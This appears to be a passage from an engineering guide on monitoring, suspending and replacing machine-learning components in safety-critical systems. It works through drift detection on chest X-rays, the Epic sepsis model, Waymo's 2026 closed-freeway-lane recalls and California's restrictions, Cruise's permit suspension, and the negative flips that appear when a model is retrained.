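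Hodge and colleagues ask engineers to specify a false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, rather than "a robust OOD detector". Both figures are necessary, but the calculation also depends on how rare unfamiliar frames are, so the requirement should include an estimate of their frequency.

Pooling the monitor's flags over time reduces false alarms. The monitor could divide the video into blocks of ten frames and raise an alarm only if it flags at least five frames in a block. If false flags were independent, a false alarm would then occur about once in 3,800 hours, and the monitor would still catch almost every block of unfamiliar frames. Pooling delays the alarm by a third of a second, in which a car at 20 metres a second travels about 7 metres.

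But false flags are not independent, because a wet patch of road or an odd shadow may trigger the monitor for as long as it stays in view. If the 1,080 false flags come in runs of 30 frames, the car has 36 runs an hour, all of which pass the five-in-ten rule. If each unfamiliar object also stays in view for 120 frames, the car meets one about every 11 hours, so there are still some 400 false alarms for each real one. To remove the repeated false alarms, engineers have to either record them, find their causes and adjust the monitor, or require a different kind of monitor to agree before the car reacts.

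### Handing over to a simpler controller

In a common arrangement, often called a Simplex architecture, the learned component drives in normal conditions, and a much simpler controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm or the car approaches a limit. The simpler controller may only be able to keep the car in its lane and brake at a fixed rate, but engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The switch that transfers control is also simple enough to verify.

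The switch has to act while the simple controller can still reach a safe state. At 20 metres a second, a car travels 7 metres before a pooled alarm is raised. If switching takes another 0.2 seconds, that adds 4 metres, and braking at 3 m/s² adds 67. The car therefore needs about 77 metres of clear road when the trouble begins. If fog limits its sensors to 60 metres, it must already be travelling below about 17 metres a second (39 mph). The monitor's delay therefore limits how fast the car can safely travel under the learned component's control, and engineers should record that speed limit in the hazard log.

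This arrangement protects people only if the simple controller has reliable inputs. If it depends on the same fogged camera, handing control to it achieves little. Stopping can also create a hazard, for instance in the middle lane of a motorway. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its monitor may have to return the task to the pilots early enough for them to take over. Hospital software usually falls back on ordinary care, which works only if the staff have kept checking patients themselves.

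### Looking for drift in batches of X-rays

A large batch of inputs can reveal that their mix has shifted, which a single frame can't. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested this on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 in an Ontario hospital system. A neural network classified each image for 14 conditions.

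The team reduced each X-ray to a list of 512 numbers with an autoencoder and added the network's 14 outputs. They then compared an older batch with a newer one by a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here k measures how similar two images are, a and a′ come from the older batch, and b and b′ come from the newer one. The result is near zero if images from different batches resemble each other as much as images from the same batch do. To judge whether a value is unusually large, a program repeatedly shuffles the images between the batches and recalculates the result.

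The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the network's overall accuracy score barely changed. Kore and colleagues take this as evidence that tracking performance alone can miss an obvious change in the patients. They are right, but COVID-19 was not one of the 14 conditions, so the network may still have performed its original task well while the new disease made that task less adequate.

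The test's sensitivity depended heavily on batch size. When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, batches of 500 images never gave a significant result, and batches of 4,000 gave one only after a 40% increase. A large hospital system may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. Sensitivity also varied with the kind of patient, for reasons the team could not explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%.

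Frequent testing brings back the problem of false alarms. At the usual significance level of 0.05, a hospital that ran an independent test every day would get about 18 false alarms a year even without drift.

A genuine shift does not necessarily do harm, either. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers of two chest X-ray networks in ways that mathematically could not affect their outputs. A monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or rotating them, the alarm rates were 97% for the internal monitor and 52% for the output monitor.

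Monitoring only the outputs is not enough either. The average change in the output probabilities best predicted a rise in their squared error, but the internal monitor best predicted a loss in the networks' ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. Both networks had failed the study's minimum standard for accuracy on these images, so the results are better evidence about monitors than about what would happen in a clinic.

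The two studies are compatible if a hospital treats a drift alarm as a reason to check the model, not as proof that it has failed. Kore and colleagues suggest using alarms to decide when to pay doctors to label a fresh sample. That sample must reflect the new mix of patients. If a model is wrong about 10% of men and 20% of women, and the hospital always checks 90 men and 10 women, it will measure an error rate of 11%. If women later make up 90% of the patients, the true rate will be 19%, but the hospital will still measure 11%.

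### The sepsis model that a hospital switched off

In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies records software to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient arrived, because nurses said there were too many.

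Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They compared a week of alerts from three weeks before each system's first COVID-19 case with a week from three weeks after it.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
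| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This would have raised the share of patients with an alert, but only to 14%, even if every patient with an alert had stayed and only the others had gone home. The other 410 or so alerts a day must have come from newly ill patients or from a change in what the model responded to.

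The count does not show whether the alerts were wrong, because nobody checked them against diagnoses. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the hospital committee responsible, call them spurious and attribute them to a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues are more cautious, noting that even accurate alerts can disrupt an overstretched ward and that the usual response to a sepsis alert may not suit a patient with COVID-19. Either explanation justified a pause, but the repair needed depends on which is correct.

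The model did not perform well even before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) covers 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 50%. At the usual threshold, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis.

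A drift monitor would not have detected this, because it compares the present with a reference period. If the model already performs badly in that period, there may be no change to detect. Only comparing the model's predictions with true outcomes at the hospital itself could reveal the problem.

People can disagree about what counts as the true outcome. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis onset, based on billing codes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the same model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

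The second version of the sepsis model is better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but could not make them more accurate.

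The study also shows why comparing alerts with later outcomes can mislead. The researchers counted a patient as a sepsis case only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers found no rise in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. A useful alert can also be counted as false if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis.

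### From alarms to action

A hospital doesn't have to wait for nurses to complain. A control chart called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would mean little on any one day. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* lists it among the methods that researchers have used to monitor medical AI. Each day's total is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the day's measurement and k is slightly above the measurement's normal value. The chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit h.

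Suppose 9% of patients normally trigger an alert, with a daily standard deviation of one percentage point. The hospital sets k at 9.5 and h at 5. If the daily figures are independent and normally distributed, the chart will give a false alarm about once every 930 days and detect a lasting rise to 10% in about 10 days. A rule that reacts to any single day above 12% would give slightly more false alarms and take about 44 days to detect the same rise.

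In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert averaged 10.6% in the second week after the first COVID-19 case. With these settings, the chart would have raised an alarm on about the fifth day of that week, at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts. A single hospital's figures vary more than the average across 24, so a real chart would need a higher limit and might raise the alarm later.

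Thresholds also have to be set locally. In the 2026 study, the alert threshold that detected 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. If each adopted the other's threshold, the first would miss far more cases and the second would have far more alerts.

Regulators have not settled what should trigger action. Aviation guidance on this is still vague, as *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) confirms. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should prompt a closer look. A manufacturer therefore has to write its own plan. For the stop-sign detector, an invented one might read:

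| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The monitor flags 5 frames in a block of 10 | The car slows down and relies on the map and radar |
| The alarm lasts two seconds, or the radar contradicts the camera about an obstacle ahead | The simple controller brings the car to a stop |
| A CUSUM chart of flagged frames passes its limit | Engineers label a fresh sample of signs from the affected routes within two days |
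| The sample shows more missed signs than the safety case allows, or any car misses a sign in ten successive frames | The safety team reopens the hazard-log entry and decides whether to restrict or suspend the detector |

As in testing before release, a fresh sample of 59 independently chosen signs with no misses is enough to support a miss rate below 5%. The engineers should draw the signs from all recent driving on those routes, not only from frames that the monitor flagged, because the unflagged frames contain the errors it failed to detect.

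## When is a component suspended after an incident, and who decides?

When field data show that a component no longer does what its safety case claims, someone must decide how much of it to switch off and what would justify switching it back on. The company that runs the component usually decides first, often within a day. A regulator may later impose stricter limits, as California did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

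### From one car to the whole fleet

| Measure | Usual trigger | Who decides | Condition for return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback mode | A run-time monitor raises an alarm in one vehicle | The vehicle's software, under rules that engineers set in advance | The alarm clears, or staff check the vehicle |
| Narrower operating domain | The incidents share a condition that the company can avoid, such as freeways or heavy rain | The company's safety committee | Evidence that a fix works in that condition |
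| Stopped fleet | Nobody knows the cause, or no limit on conditions would avoid it | The company's senior managers | A known cause and a tested fix, usually with a gradual return |
| Restricted permit | The regulator finds a danger in part of the operation | The authority that issued the permit | The authority accepts the company's evidence |
| Suspended or revoked permit | The danger affects the whole operation, or the company misled the regulator | The same authority | It lifts the suspension; after a revocation, the company usually has to apply again |
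| Recall | The manufacturer or the regulator finds a safety defect | In the US, usually the manufacturer | None as such: the product may stay in use while the manufacturer prepares a remedy |

Under US vehicle law, a recall requires a company to report a safety defect and remedy it, often with a software update sent wirelessly. Waymo filed one of its November recalls after every car had already received the update. A company can issue a recall or suspend a component without doing the other.

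Narrowing the operating domain helps only if the company can enforce the limit without relying on the faulty component. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways by leaving freeways out of their routes, but a rule against entering closed lanes would have achieved nothing, because the cars had failed to recognise them. Fallback mode has a similar weakness, since it depends on the car detecting that something is wrong.

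### Waymo's first freeway recall

The fullest account of the spring incidents is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, and amended on 2 July. According to the amended report, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to make the cars better at noticing and responding to closures.

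On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated an open freeway lane from a closed one. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who told a television station that his car reached 70 mph in the construction lane while nobody answered the couple's calls for help. The car eventually drove to a residential neighbourhood and stopped. If his account is right, the car accelerated where its fallback mode should have slowed it down.

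The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes. A more senior body, the Safety Board, asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Unlike a bad batch of brake parts, a software defect is present in every car that runs the same software.

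This division of work between the two bodies is sensible. The committee could impose a restriction within a day, because lifting it later would do little harm if the alarm proved false. The board took 20 days over the recall, but the cars were already off the freeways by then.

Waymo describes the defect as a failure to recognise the construction zone "and/or" too much priority given to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. These two causes need different repairs. A detector that misses cones may need more training images, while a planner that detects the cones but drives between them to avoid another hazard needs a change in how it weighs hazards. Waymo attributes the Phoenix entries to the first cause and the Bay Area entries to either or both. The measures it introduced after Phoenix may therefore have worked as intended but been irrelevant to what happened in May.

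All thirteen entries happened on just three days. The cars run much the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the next to arrive will probably misread it too. A company could limit this by closing that stretch of road to its whole fleet as soon as one car enters a closure, instead of waiting for a committee to meet. It would need to learn of the first entry quickly, perhaps by comparing its cars' positions with the closures that road authorities publish. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that give local emergency officials a similar power. They can declare a temporary no-entry zone, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of the message.

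### When did freeway driving resume?

In the 17 June version of the form, Waymo told NHTSA only that it would improve the software and introduce new operating procedures. The July version describes the finished remedy. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in these zones, changed how it prepares for planned closures, and expanded what remote staff can do to help. It began updating the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June.

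According to the same form, Waymo "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, but Sataua reports that the company brought freeway rides back gradually from late July. The June date is more reliable for the cars' return to freeways, because Waymo gave it to a federal regulator within about a week of the event. Both dates could be right if the cars first drove with few or no paying passengers, but neither source confirms this.

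On the June date, the restriction had lasted 37 days. Only nine days separated the first update from the return.

### Eleven more entries

The remedy did not end the problem. Citing the November recall documents, CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. The last three cars entered lanes marked off with cones, three days after Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in Wilkins' *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

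California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's driverless-car permits, described fewer incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV described three cars entering a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The DMV also described a car that tried the next day to pass a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. Video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

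If these dates are right, the three cars of 5 November are among the first eight, and the three of 9 November are separate. But KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), published on 17 November, places the Burlingame entries "last week", which fits 9 November better. The DMV and Waymo may have dated the same event differently. The total in the recall documents is eleven either way.

On 11 November the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. After the order became public on 17 November, Waymo paused driverless freeway driving everywhere, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It continued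 to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its service on surface streets did not change.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire driverless fleet, with both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

- The closed-lane recall has no final remedy. As of CarScoops' report on 30 November, Waymo was dealing with the defect by keeping the cars off freeways.
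- The other concerns intersections where a person directs the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it follows a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer. Waymo had completed that update on 6 November.

Waymo was slower to act in the autumn than in the spring. In May its committee restricted freeway driving within a day of the seven entries. In the autumn there were eight entries in just over five weeks, and the published accounts contain no mention of a general freeway restriction before California's order. Waymo had already conducted a recall for this hazard, so one further entry should have been enough to make it reconsider restricting freeway driving. It may have waited because the entries were scattered and looked unrelated, or because it expected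 the November update to be enough.

Before it allows the system back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway hazards. It has given no timeline, and none of the published accounts says how reliable the system must be. "Reliably" could mean that the system enters one closure in a thousand or one in a million, and the company would need very different evidence for each.

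### A flooded road

Waymo handled another hazard that spring almost entirely by narrowing the operating domain. On 20 April, an unoccupied car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on. The detector worked, so the error was in how the car responded.

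Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed the cars' maps that same day, to keep them away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall the 3,791 vehicles with the driving system as it was before the 20 April changes. Waymo thus treated the approved operating domain as part of the product, so a new limit on where the cars may go could serve as an interim remedy while the software still had the defect.

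In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the remedy as "not supplied" and required an amended report.

It was right to insist, because weather limits protect a car only if the forecast is good and the map shows which roads flood. Neither would help if a water main burst on a dry day. The freeway restriction is much easier to rely on because the locations of freeways are fixed. Weather limits were still reasonable for a few weeks, since they took effect within hours, whereas a change to the car's behaviour would have needed new tests.

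### Keeping the evidence

Investigators need the data from an incident, and these are easy to lose. Cameras and lidars produce far more than a car can store for long, so a car may keep only the recordings around a trigger such as a collision or hard braking. A car that drives smoothly down a closed lane may set off neither. Once anyone learns of an entry, the company should stop the deletion of:

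- the complete sensor recordings, from well before the entry until the car has stopped, with their hashes;
- the exact model, software, settings and map that the car was using;
- the detector's outputs and the paths that the planner considered;
- messages and calls between the car, its passengers and remote staff;
- the same records from cars that passed the same closure correctly.

The last item is easy to forget. Without it, engineers know how many cars went wrong but not how many were in the same situation, and they can't compare a car that detected the cones with one that didn't.

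Engineers can then replay the recording through the old software. If the software chooses the closed lane again, they have probably captured the conditions that matter. If it doesn't, something is missing, perhaps a remote instruction or an older map. This test requires a copy of the old version, so a company should archive one before it updates the fleet.

### Reopening the hazard log and the safety case

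In the hazard log, an incident reopens an entry, cancels the acceptance of its remaining risk, and may add causes that nobody had listed. Waymo's own log is not public. An invented entry for "car drives at speed into a closed freeway lane" might have changed like this:

| Date in 2026 | New evidence | Change to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Six entries past ramp closure signs | Reopen; add the cause "ramp signs not recognised"; restrict freeway driving |
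| 19 May | Seven entries between cones | Add "cones not recognised" and "other hazards given priority"; record that the April measures do not cover them |
| 25 June | Test results for the new software | Accept the remaining risk, on condition that any further entry cancels the acceptance |
| First entry in October | The hazard has recurred after the remedy | Cancel the acceptance; restrict freeway driving; search all recordings since June for similar cases |
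| 9 November | Three entries after the latest update | Record that the update was not sufficient; require a new analysis of causes |

The fourth row of this invented log departs from what Waymo is known to have done. The difference comes from the condition in the third row, which sets in advance what the company will do if the hazard returns. This matters because people who have just spent weeks on a repair are badly placed to judge whether one more entry is evidence against the repair.

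Engineers find the claim in the safety case that the incident contradicts, then trace the higher claims that depend on it. Suppose the claim is that closed lanes do not lead to cars driving among road workers, and its evidence is a set of tests on the June software. The October entries show that those tests missed something, so the claim loses its support, as does every claim above that depends on it, up to the claim that the car is safe enough for freeways.

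The claim for surface streets may still hold, but the engineers have to check that too. City streets also have cones and road workers, and the car presumably uses much the same software to recognise them. The company can argue that speeds are lower and stopping is easier, but it should write that argument down and support it with results from city work zones, rather than assume the problem is limited to freeways.

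### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost its California permits in October 2023 after a crash. On 2 October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV acted after claims that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before it showed the dragging.

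The DMV's order of 24 October 2023 suspended Cruise's permits, though the paper describes them as revoked in one place and suspended in another. The distinction made little practical difference, because Cruise never regained permission to drive without a human. In 2024 Cruise also agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over crash reports that omitted the dragging.

The missing part of the video, which showed the car moving off with a person underneath, was the most important for judging the driving system. Another driver was at fault for the first impact, and perhaps no car could have avoided the second. Moving off was the driving system's error, and the system would probably have repeated it in a similar crash.

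Weeks earlier, the DMV had treated the same company much more mildly. In August 2023, Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only order a permit suspended or revoked. It chose instead to persuade Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

The October crash was also far worse than anything in August, so the severity of the injury may explain part of the change. But disclosure matters to a regulator because nearly all the evidence in a safety case comes from the company's own logs. If the regulator can't trust the company's account of one crash, it has reason to doubt the test results and mileage figures too, and new test results from the same company won't easily restore its confidence.

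Pony.ai, another developer, regained its permit more easily. In October 2021 one of its test cars hit a road divider and a traffic sign, and California withdrew the company's permit. Investigators traced the crash to tiny rounding differences, which a diagnostic program could mistake for an error in the car's position. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, NHTSA found the remedy sufficient for the three cars affected, and by late 2022 the DMV had reinstated the permit for testing with a safety driver on board.

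That was an ordinary software fault, so engineers could point to the lines they had changed, but Waymo has to justify its return by how often its new version goes wrong.

### Who has the legal power to order a stop?

**US recall law** leaves the first decision to the manufacturer. Once the manufacturer determines that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. Waymo's Safety Board made the freeway decision on a Monday, and the company reported it that Friday. NHTSA can open an investigation and, after giving the manufacturer a hearing, order a recall. It can't suspend a driving permit because it doesn't issue them.

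NHTSA can follow up on a recall for years. It reminded Waymo in its reply to the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), that the company owes eight quarterly progress reports and then three annual ones. NHTSA can also open a recall query if it suspects that a remedy has failed, as it did in November 2026 over school buses. Waymo had admitted in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars which had stopped for a school bus could set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

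Crash reporting is a poor way to find hazards of this kind. The California Assembly's paper counts 927 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026. Such a count would include none of the eleven autumn entries. NHTSA told Waymo in its opening letter that the school-bus investigation began with a single media report.

**California** has more direct control, because a manufacturer may not deploy driverless cars on its public roads without a permit from the California DMV. Since April 2026 the DMV has also been able to impose limited restrictions. It can reduce the fleet, limit the hours, area, types of road or weather in which the cars drive, or require a person on board. The manufacturer must submit data on how it has dealt with the deficiency to have a restriction lifted. These powers let the DMV close the freeways to the cars and leave the streets open after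 eleven entries that hurt nobody, when a regulator that could only ban a company outright would hesitate.

The new rules require companies to report collisions, system failures, immobilised cars and, during testing, hard braking. A car that drives smoothly into a closed lane may not fit any of these categories. The DMV is more likely to hear of it from the police. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that since July officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for an apparent traffic violation, which the manufacturer must answer within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour on its own initiative.

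The state's utilities commission separately decides whether a company may charge for rides. On 14 August, the commission approved a Waymo filing under its rules on paid rides, over six months after Waymo first submitted it (CPUC, 2026). That approval did not prevent the DMV's order three months later.

**Medical devices** are regulated by the FDA. A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report this within 10 working days. It has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The FDA sorts recalls into three classes by the danger to patients. Most recalls are voluntary. But if a device would probably cause serious harm or death, the FDA can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it and to tell hospitals to stop using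 it, and can then require a recall. A hospital can switch software off without permission, as the University of Michigan's did with its sepsis alerts.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report when a system leads to a death, serious damage to health or another listed harm. They must report as soon as they establish a probable link between the system and the harm, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must also investigate, but until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

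A car that entered a closed lane and hurt nobody would not count as a serious incident under that definition. Under the other, broader duty, a provider with reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, even if nobody has been harmed. National authorities can also order these steps.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A European robotaxi with Waymo's problem would come under vehicle approval law instead. For most medical devices, the existing device rules still govern reports of physical harm, and the Act mainly adds reports of incidents that involve fundamental rights.

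### How dangerous is an entry that hurts nobody?

Waymo bases its argument on its overall record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It has called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and points out that the Route 101 entries caused no injury or collision. If a ban sends passengers back to human drivers, it may cause more injuries than it prevents.

The regulator's argument concerns the danger to road workers, which a low average risk elsewhere does not reduce. The workers did not choose to share their workplace with a driverless car, one travelling at freeway speed could kill several of them, and the problem returned after Waymo had reported a remedy.

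The disagreement depends on how likely each entry into a closed lane is to kill someone and on how many miles the cars drive. For a rough calculation, suppose that human drivers cause one death per 200 million freeway miles, that Waymo's cars drive a million freeway miles a week, and that they never kill anyone except in closed lanes. Over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, the cars would save about 0.03 lives outside closed lanes. Eleven entries into closed lanes would outweigh that benefit if each had more than about a 1 in 400 chance of killing someone. If the cars drove ten times as far, the threshold would be about 1 in 40.

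The real risk of a collision is unknown. Eleven entries without a collision show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 24% per entry, and they are weaker evidence if several cars entered the same closure. The lack of injuries so far is therefore weak support for Waymo's side. To settle the question, it would help to know the freeway mileage, how many closures the cars passed correctly, how far they were from the nearest workers, and whether each car slowed down.

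Waymo's crash comparison is not evidence against the DMV's decision either, because it covers only surface streets, which California left open. The state withdrew permission only where the company lacked a comparable record and where its June remedy had visibly fallen short. That makes this an easier case than it appears in headlines about a safe company and a strict regulator. The decision would be harder if a hazard recurred on the same streets that produced the good record. The regulator would then have to weigh a known reduction in injuries against a danger it could not yet measure.

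Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, would set the threshold much higher than the human average. He told Sataua that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand. Applying that standard to every mile of driving could delay a technology that already prevents injuries. The standard is more convincing for a hazard that the company has already reported as fixed, because if the hazard returns, that is also evidence that the company's tests did not measure what they were supposed to.

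## How is a replacement model approved and put into service?

A suspended component usually returns as a new version, which for a learned component is often a retrained model. Replacing an assured version with another, called supersession, needs its own justification because training that removes one error can create others in cases the old version handled correctly.

### Why retraining is not a local repair

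Retraining a detector to fix one fault can change how it handles other objects. When developers add pictures of half-hidden cones to the training set, the training program adjusts weights throughout the network, including those the detector uses to find pedestrians and stop signs. Developers can't trace these effects the way a programmer can trace which parts of a program depend on a corrected if-statement.

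Suppose testers run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 cases, and accuracy rises from 95% to 96%.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The new version fixes 300 old errors and makes 200 new ones. Two equally accurate versions would almost never differ by that much by chance, so the gain is real. But the new version does more harm than the old one if its new errors are, on average, more than one and a half times as harmful as the errors it fixed. Comparing the two accuracy figures can't show this, because they would be the same if the new version had fixed 100 errors and made no new ones.

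In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), Yan, Xiong and colleagues call the 200 new errors negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of all cases, here 2%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides that rate by the new version's error rate, which gives 50%, meaning that half of the new version's errors are on cases the old version got right. A third measure divides the number of flips by the number expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In that case, the new version would get 4% of the 9,500 previously correct cases wrong, or 380, so the 200 actual flips are 53% of the expected number.

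Negative flips occur even when no one intended to change the model's behavior. Yan and colleagues compared two networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each classified 78.3% of a standard set of photographs correctly, but they disagreed on 10.4%. If each was right on half of those disagreements, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on about 5% of the photographs without improving overall accuracy.

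### Training for fewer flips

The simplest remedy is to give extra weight to training examples that the old version got right. It worked poorly. Yan and colleagues found that it lowered the flip rate slightly on one collection of photographs and raised it from 7.8% to 11.1% on another. Their better method, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

penalty = Σ (α + β × cᵢ) × dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance between the two versions' outputs on example i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old version was right and 0 if it was wrong. The penalty for differing from the old version is therefore largest on examples the old version got right. This penalty cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging several networks in both the old and the new version lowered the flip rate to 1.70% but required about 16 times as many parameters, which is a lot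 for a car's computer.

Adding new categories makes flips more likely, because the network has to fit more classes into the same space. A team that teaches its detector a new roadworks sign may find it now misses some stop signs. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, give the new classes an artificial bonus during training and remove it afterwards, which forces the network to separate the old classes more clearly. They also train the network to copy correct answers from both the old version and a freshly trained one. The flip rate on photographs fell from 9.15% to 6.02%, but overall error rose from 32.9% to 34.1%. A variant achieved almost the same flip rate without the rise in overall error.

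The percentages come from photographs of everyday things, so they may not apply to road signs. No method brought the flip rate to zero, so someone still has to check each flip.

Developers can sometimes avoid replacing the old model. They can keep it, add a second detector for cones, and have the car react when either detector reports one. The car will then still react to every cone the old model detects. This takes more computation and causes more false alarms, so it suits hazards where a false alarm does little harm. It would be a bad way to fix a detector that already makes the car brake for signs that aren't there.

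### From a repaired model to a fleet

Suppose Detector 3.2 has missed several stop signs in low sun, and its developers have trained version 3.3. The safety team first classifies the change, because the type of change determines how much of the old safety case the team can keep.

| Change | What usually still holds | What the team has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New confidence cut-off | Data and training records | Tests for misses and false alarms; tests of the whole car |
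| Retraining on more images | Hazards, requirements, checks of the car's computer | Data validation, verification, tests of the whole car |
| A new class of sign | Most hazards, checks of the car's computer | The same, plus requirements for the new class |
| A new camera | Most hazards and requirements | Evidence that the data are relevant, verification, integration tests |
| A new city | Training records, checks of the car's computer | Hazards, operating domain, tests on local roads |

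Retraining also affects the run-time monitors. A monitor that measures how far a frame lies from the training data uses values computed inside the network. Retraining changes what those values mean, so engineers have to recalculate the averages and set the alarm threshold again. Otherwise, the car's alarm may not work properly, even if the new detector is better than the old one.

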